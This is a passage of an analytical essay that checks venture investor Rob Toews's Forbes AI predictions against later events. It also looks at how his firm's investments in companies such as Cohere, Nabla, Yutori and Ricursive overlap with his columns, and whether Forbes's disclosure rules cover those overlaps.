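He is sometimes careless about policy details. In his 2025 grades he wrote that President Trump had issued an order that "bans states from implementing any AI regulations at all". A president can't do that by executive order. The order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds.

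His views on rights for AI are more cautious. In *5 More AI Predictions For The Year 2030* (2026), which TechNews' *美風投家 2030 年五大 AI 預言* (2026) dates to 21 June, he predicts that by 2030 people will argue about legal rights for AI in court, in election campaigns and at dinner. He does not predict that many places will grant such rights. He expects the debate to grow because AI personalities will become richer, people will grow more attached to them, and humanoid robots will make them seem more like people than objects. A political debate can begin without evidence that an AI can suffer or has interests to protect, and none of these trends provides such evidence. In a sense the debate has already begun, since Idaho passed a law denying legal personhood to AI in 2022 and Utah did the same in 2024.

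### Three predictions for 2026

Toews's own grades for 2026 are due later in December, but the record already says a good deal about three of the predictions.

Toews predicted that Anthropic would go public in 2026 because it would need the capital, and that OpenAI would not. In November Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. That puts it close to a listing, though companies can still postpone at this stage. For his prediction about Anthropic to be correct, its shares must start trading by 31 December. By June he was telling Hg that both companies would go public, but he gave no dates, so this doesn't contradict his prediction.

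He also predicted that Sam Altman would step down as OpenAI's chief executive in a carefully staged handover, most likely to Fidji Simo. Altman was still chief executive in late November, when Axios (2026) published *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*. The prediction looks wrong with less than a month left.

His prediction that talk of AGI and superintelligence would become "far less common" looks even worse. He expected leaders such as Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei to talk less about superintelligence and more about how companies use AI. Instead, the Axios article was about a public argument, involving both men, over whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The same month, the philosopher Carissa Véliz complained that one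 alarming forecast about AI destroying humanity had brought her dozens of press requests in a couple of days. In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, Véliz (2026) wrote that her readers had probably been unable to avoid hearing about it.

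## Where the investing and the writing meet

Toews's investing can affect his columns in four ways. It can influence which subjects he picks, because he spends his working days on what Radical might fund. It gives him access to founders, researchers and unpublished results that most writers don't have. It supplies examples, because the companies he knows best are those he has studied or backed. It can also give him a financial interest in what readers conclude. Only the last of these is a conflict of interest in the strict sense, but a narrow choice of subjects or examples can also mislead readers.

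Toews had an interest to disclose to readers if Radical already held shares in a company when he wrote about it, but he may have had none if Radical invested later. Public dates aren't always enough to tell whether he had one, because a venture firm usually talks to a company for weeks or months before it announces an investment.

| Company | What Toews wrote | When Radical invested | Which came first |
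|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 2022 column on language start-ups | About two years earlier | Investment |
| BirchAI | Both 2022 columns on language AI | By February 2022 | Investment |
| Twelve Labs | 2022 column on language start-ups | By March 2022 | Investment, probably by weeks |
| Hebbia, Writer | 2022 column on language start-ups | By January 2024 and November 2024 | Column |
| Nabla Bio | Grades published in December 2025 | 2023 | Investment |
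| Yutori | Web-agent prediction (December 2024) and its grade (December 2025) | March 2025 | Prediction, then investment, then grade |
| Generalist | Grades published in December 2025 | June 2026 | Column |
| Ricursive | Predictions published in December 2025 | January 2026 | Column, by about a month |
| Emerald AI, Crusoe | Energy forecast of June 2026 | 2024 and October 2025 | Investment |

### Language AI in 2022

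Toews (2022), in *Language Is The Next Great Frontier In AI*, argued that language AI was about to move from research into everyday use. He credited the transformer, a neural network that processes all the words in a text at once instead of one at a time, as earlier networks did. It uses a mechanism called attention to weigh which words are relevant to each other. Because computers can do this work in parallel, engineers could train much larger models on much more text, which needed no human labels. A few big companies trained these general models, and start-ups adapted them with a little of their own data. A second column that spring, *A Wave Of Billion-Dollar Language AI Startups Is Coming*, surveyed the start-ups.

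Toews's main forecast, that language AI would generate "many billions of dollars of value", was right and if anything too modest. OpenAI alone grew from $6 billion to $20 billion in annualised revenue during 2025, according to figures Toews gave later.

Toews was less right about what people would pay for. In the first column, he repeated a nickname for text generation, "NLP's party trick" (NLP is natural language processing). In the second, according to passages that readers saved on the highlighting site Glasp, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said the biggest opportunity for developers was in models like BERT, which analyse existing text. Toews reported that Cohere was moving that way and listed uses such as customer support and content moderation. Then ChatGPT, a text generator, set off the boom. By 2024 Cohere was promoting its Command models, which generate text, while critics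 questioned its valuation (Fortune, 2024). Toews had access to Gomez, one of the transformer's inventors, but Gomez's advice was a poor guide to the next two years.

Cohere has still grown. In 2025 it raised $500 million at a valuation of $6.8 billion. Radical, already a shareholder, co-led the round and so helped set that price. Radical's newsletter *Building AI Factories* put Cohere's annualised revenue at $150 million that October. The valuation was about 45 times that figure. OpenAI's revenue at the end of the year was more than a hundred times Cohere's.

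The subject, language models, suited Radical well. Radical's newsletter ran an excerpt from the first column in the same week that it announced Cohere's $125 million funding round, in which the firm took part. This doesn't prove that Toews chose the subject to help Cohere, since language models deserved the attention and Radical may have hired him partly because he already thought so.

A copy of the first column saved in December 2023 does include a disclosure, a closing note that Toews is a partner at Radical, "which is an investor in BirchAI". He had quoted BirchAI's co-founder Yinhan Liu, a natural person to ask because Liu was also the lead author of RoBERTa, Facebook's improved version of BERT. BirchAI uses language models, but neither the column nor the note mentions Cohere, a company that builds them and in which Radical also has a stake.

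Radical's excerpt of the same column omits the BirchAI note, so a missing note in the firm's other excerpts is not evidence that Forbes left one out. It remains unclear whether Forbes printed a note with the second column or the later ones discussed here.

The passages of the second column that appear on Glasp name more than two dozen companies besides Cohere, BirchAI and Twelve Labs, including AI21, a direct competitor of Cohere, so the column did not read like a list of Radical's holdings. Still, Toews called Twelve Labs "exciting" the same month the company announced its seed round, and Radical Ventures credits him with leading its investment in the company. An investor who has just put money into a company can hardly judge it neutrally, even if he is sincere.

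Hebbia and Writer also appear in the column. Radical's introduction did not include either among the firm's portfolio companies, but Radical later backed both. The writing may have helped the investing in these cases, since surveying a field for a column is also a good way to find companies to fund. Founders may also be more willing to talk to an investor who has already described their work to a large audience.

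### Scaling laws in robots and proteins

Toews predicted in December 2024 that researchers would find and exploit scaling laws beyond text, particularly in robotics and biology. A scaling law is a regular, measurable improvement in an AI model as its data, size or computing power grows. It is usually a power law, with error proportional to C^(-a), where C is the computing power and a is a constant. If a is 0.1, every tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by about a fifth. A company that knows this relationship for its models can estimate how well a larger one will perform before paying to train it.

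A year later he judged the prediction correct. In robotics, his main evidence was a November 2025 blog post from Generalist showing that its models improved along a power law. He also cited Waymo's research on predicting and planning vehicle movement, and work on proteins by the start-ups Profluent and Nabla Bio.

NFX now lists Toews as a director of both Generalist and Nabla, but only Nabla was a known Radical investment when he wrote. Robotics 24/7's *Generalist raises $400M to scale physical AI* lists Radical among Generalist's new investors, and Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026) dates the announcement to 4 June. On the public record, Toews praised Generalist's evidence six months before his firm led its round. Radical may already have been interested in the company when he wrote, but there is no evidence of this.

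Nabla is a more serious problem. Radical Ventures' *Nabla Bio* dates the firm's investment to 2023, before the prediction and the grade. Nabla's evidence also looks the weakest of the four. Toews wrote that the company's work indicated a scaling law for test-time compute, the computing power a model uses on each problem after training. But in the passage he quoted, Nabla's team said they "believe" this "will become" a scaling law, and that biology "may" soon follow language models. A forecast by a company with an interest in it doesn't establish that the law exists.

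Without Nabla, Toews has only Profluent to support the biology half of his grade. If he also leaves out Generalist, his evidence for the robotics half is Waymo, if self-driving cars count as robots, and what he had heard about another start-up, Physical Intelligence. He could still defend marking the prediction right, but with less confidence.

Toews added, without giving a source, that scaling laws had emerged for other kinds of data, including "video understanding", though the results "have not always been published". NFX lists him as a director of Twelve Labs, which builds video models, so he may have seen private results. Early information like this makes an investor worth reading, but readers have no way to check it.

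### Web agents

Toews was stricter about web agents, AI systems that browse websites and carry out tasks. In December 2024, he predicted that they would become the next big consumer use of AI. Three months later, according to Reuters' *Former Meta executives raise $15 million for AI assistant startup* (2025), he led the funding round for Yutori, which makes such agents. In December 2025, he named Yutori among the companies that had released products, but marked the prediction wrong because none had "seen serious mainstream adoption".

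It counts in Toews's favour that he didn't claim a success, since he could have pointed to the products from Yutori, OpenAI and Anthropic. But he gave up little, because most readers could see for themselves that few people used web agents. His assessment also fitted Yutori's pitch, since a start-up that promises better agents has a stronger case if existing ones are unreliable. Yutori's funding announcement quoted Toews on the founders' belief that the usual way of building agents would "never fully work at scale". He also ended his explanation by suggesting that 2026 might be the breakthrough year.

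The investment didn't simply follow from his columns either. In *Agents Are The Future Of AI. Where Are The Startup Opportunities?*, Toews (2024) wrote that general-purpose agents did not work reliably and that start-ups should build for a particular industry or task. Yutori eventually wants to build a general personal assistant, though its first product, Scouts, was narrower. It watches websites and emails the user when, say, a tennis court becomes free. In *Ex-Meta AI leaders debut an agent that scours the web for you*, Goldman (2025) reported that the company had no plans to charge for Scouts. Toews told Goldman that in a young start-up the team matters more than the idea, the product or the market. His columns could therefore be a poor guide to what he will fund, because they are mostly about ideas and markets.

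### Ricursive and the forecast about drug companies

In his predictions for 2026, Toews wrote that many more AI companies would begin building their own chips. One reason was that AI could cut chip design time from two or three years to perhaps two or three weeks. He wrote that Ricursive Intelligence, a "buzzy new startup" that had emerged the month before, was working on this.

About a month later, Ricursive announced a $300 million round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners at a $4 billion valuation, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised the company. In *The Race for Self-Improving AI*, Toews (2026) announced that Radical had joined the round. He called the founders "literally the best people on planet Earth to build this company" and again said that chip design would take a few weeks instead of a few years.

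Toews's column ran too soon before the announcement to rule out an interest in Ricursive. Investors in a round that large have to study the company, agree on terms and sign documents, so Radical could have been in talks when he wrote. It could also have joined late, since it did not lead the round. Only Radical and Ricursive know when the talks began. If they were under way when he wrote, Toews had a reason to want readers to think well of Ricursive, even though Radical did not yet own any shares.

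On the same list, Toews predicted that a large drug company would buy one of the leading protein AI start-ups in 2026. He argued that only "a handful of people on earth" could build the best AI for designing antibodies from scratch, and that drug companies could get them by buying a start-up. Radical had owned shares in Nabla, which designs antibodies with AI, for about two years and would probably profit if it were sold.

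The forecast may be sincere, and Nabla's partnerships with large drug companies give Toews good reason to know what those companies want. But he was in effect telling potential buyers to hurry because companies like Nabla are scarce. His firm's financial interest matches his conclusion more closely here than in any of the other cases.

### Less energy per task, more energy in total

In June 2026, Toews predicted that by 2030 AI would "consume much less energy than it does today". Taken alone, the headline looks bad for two of Radical's investments: Emerald AI, which helps data centres get power from crowded grids, and Crusoe, which builds data centres. Radical took part in Crusoe's $1.375 billion round, announced in October 2025 (Crusoe, 2025).

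The text of the forecast is much less threatening to them. Toews thinks the energy needed for a given task could fall "perhaps millions of times", but says he is not predicting a fall in AI's total energy use. If the energy per task fell a millionfold, people would have to give AI a million times as many tasks to keep the total level. Toews expects demand to keep up, and in the Hg interview he cited the Jevons paradox, in which making a resource cheaper to use can increase how much of it people use. That can happen, but he doesn't estimate whether demand would grow anywhere near a millionfold.

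His comparison with the brain is also imprecise. A brain runs on about 20 watts and a large data centre on a gigawatt, the power of 50 million brains. But a data centre serves many people at once, so the ratio doesn't show how much energy it wastes on each task. Toews says the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt told Congress that AI would eventually use 99% of the world's electricity. Toews's forecast doesn't refute that claim, because it is about total use, and Toews declined to predict that the total would fall.

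It is hard to say which way Radical's interests push him here. Cheaper AI might reduce the need for Emerald and Crusoe, but it would help companies that sell more efficient chips or models, and application companies that pay for computing power. When a firm invests in every layer of the industry, most forecasts help some of its companies and hurt others. The exception is a forecast that people will want much less AI than investors expect, which would hurt nearly all of them.

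Toews has made at least one prediction that was awkward for Crusoe. In December 2025, two months after the Crusoe round, he wrote that investors would start to question how long AI chips keep their value. A company that spreads the cost of $1 billion of chips over five years records an expense of $200 million a year, and spreading it over two years instead raises that to $500 million. Shorter periods would make companies that rent out AI chips look less profitable, including Crusoe, whose cloud business Toews and fellow Radical partner Katz had described as "fast-growing".

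### Forbes's rules and the case for investor-columnists

Under Forbes's September 2025 rules, contributors must avoid "any real or perceived conflicts of interest" or discuss them with an editor, and must disclose any approved conflict in the story. The rules may have been different in 2022. John Koetsier, another Forbes contributor, writes in *Disclosures* that Forbes requires a disclosure whenever a story mentions or quotes a client.

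The BirchAI note fits Koetsier's description of the rule, since Toews had quoted the company's co-founder. Forbes's wording is broader and could also cover Cohere in a column about language models, or Nabla in a forecast that drug companies will buy protein start-ups, whether or not Toews named them. But the rule depends heavily on contributors raising these questions themselves, because Forbes supervises them lightly.

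Fortune (2014) described the argument that websites should publish writers like Toews because people with experience and a stake in the markets may provide better information. They also cost a website little or nothing. Slashdot's *An Incomplete History of Forbes as a Platform for Scams* quotes Nieman Lab's objection that many contributors write about their main job, where they have both expertise and conflicts of interest.

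Toews's knowledge helps his writing. When he was explaining to business readers in the spring of 2022 how AI could search inside videos, he could ask the people building it. But a board director also knows things he can't publish. If few people were using Yutori's product, for example, Toews would probably know but would have to keep the figures confidential. His readers can benefit from his general understanding, but may not get the most useful facts behind it.

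The argument that investors have a stake in being right is weaker. Because a venture fund depends on a few large successes, it rewards people for spotting them early. Readers of a forecast want to know how likely it is to come true, and estimating that takes a different skill. Toews can't profit like a dishonest stock promoter, who praises a share and sells it the next day, because shares in private companies are hard to sell quickly. The benefits to him are slower, such as attracting founders to Radical or customers and later investors to its companies.

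It would help if Toews's note listed every Radical company in the field a column covers, including those he doesn't name. This would take only a few lines. Readers would have learned about Cohere from such a list in February 2022, but they might not have learned about Ricursive, because venture firms usually keep their negotiations secret.
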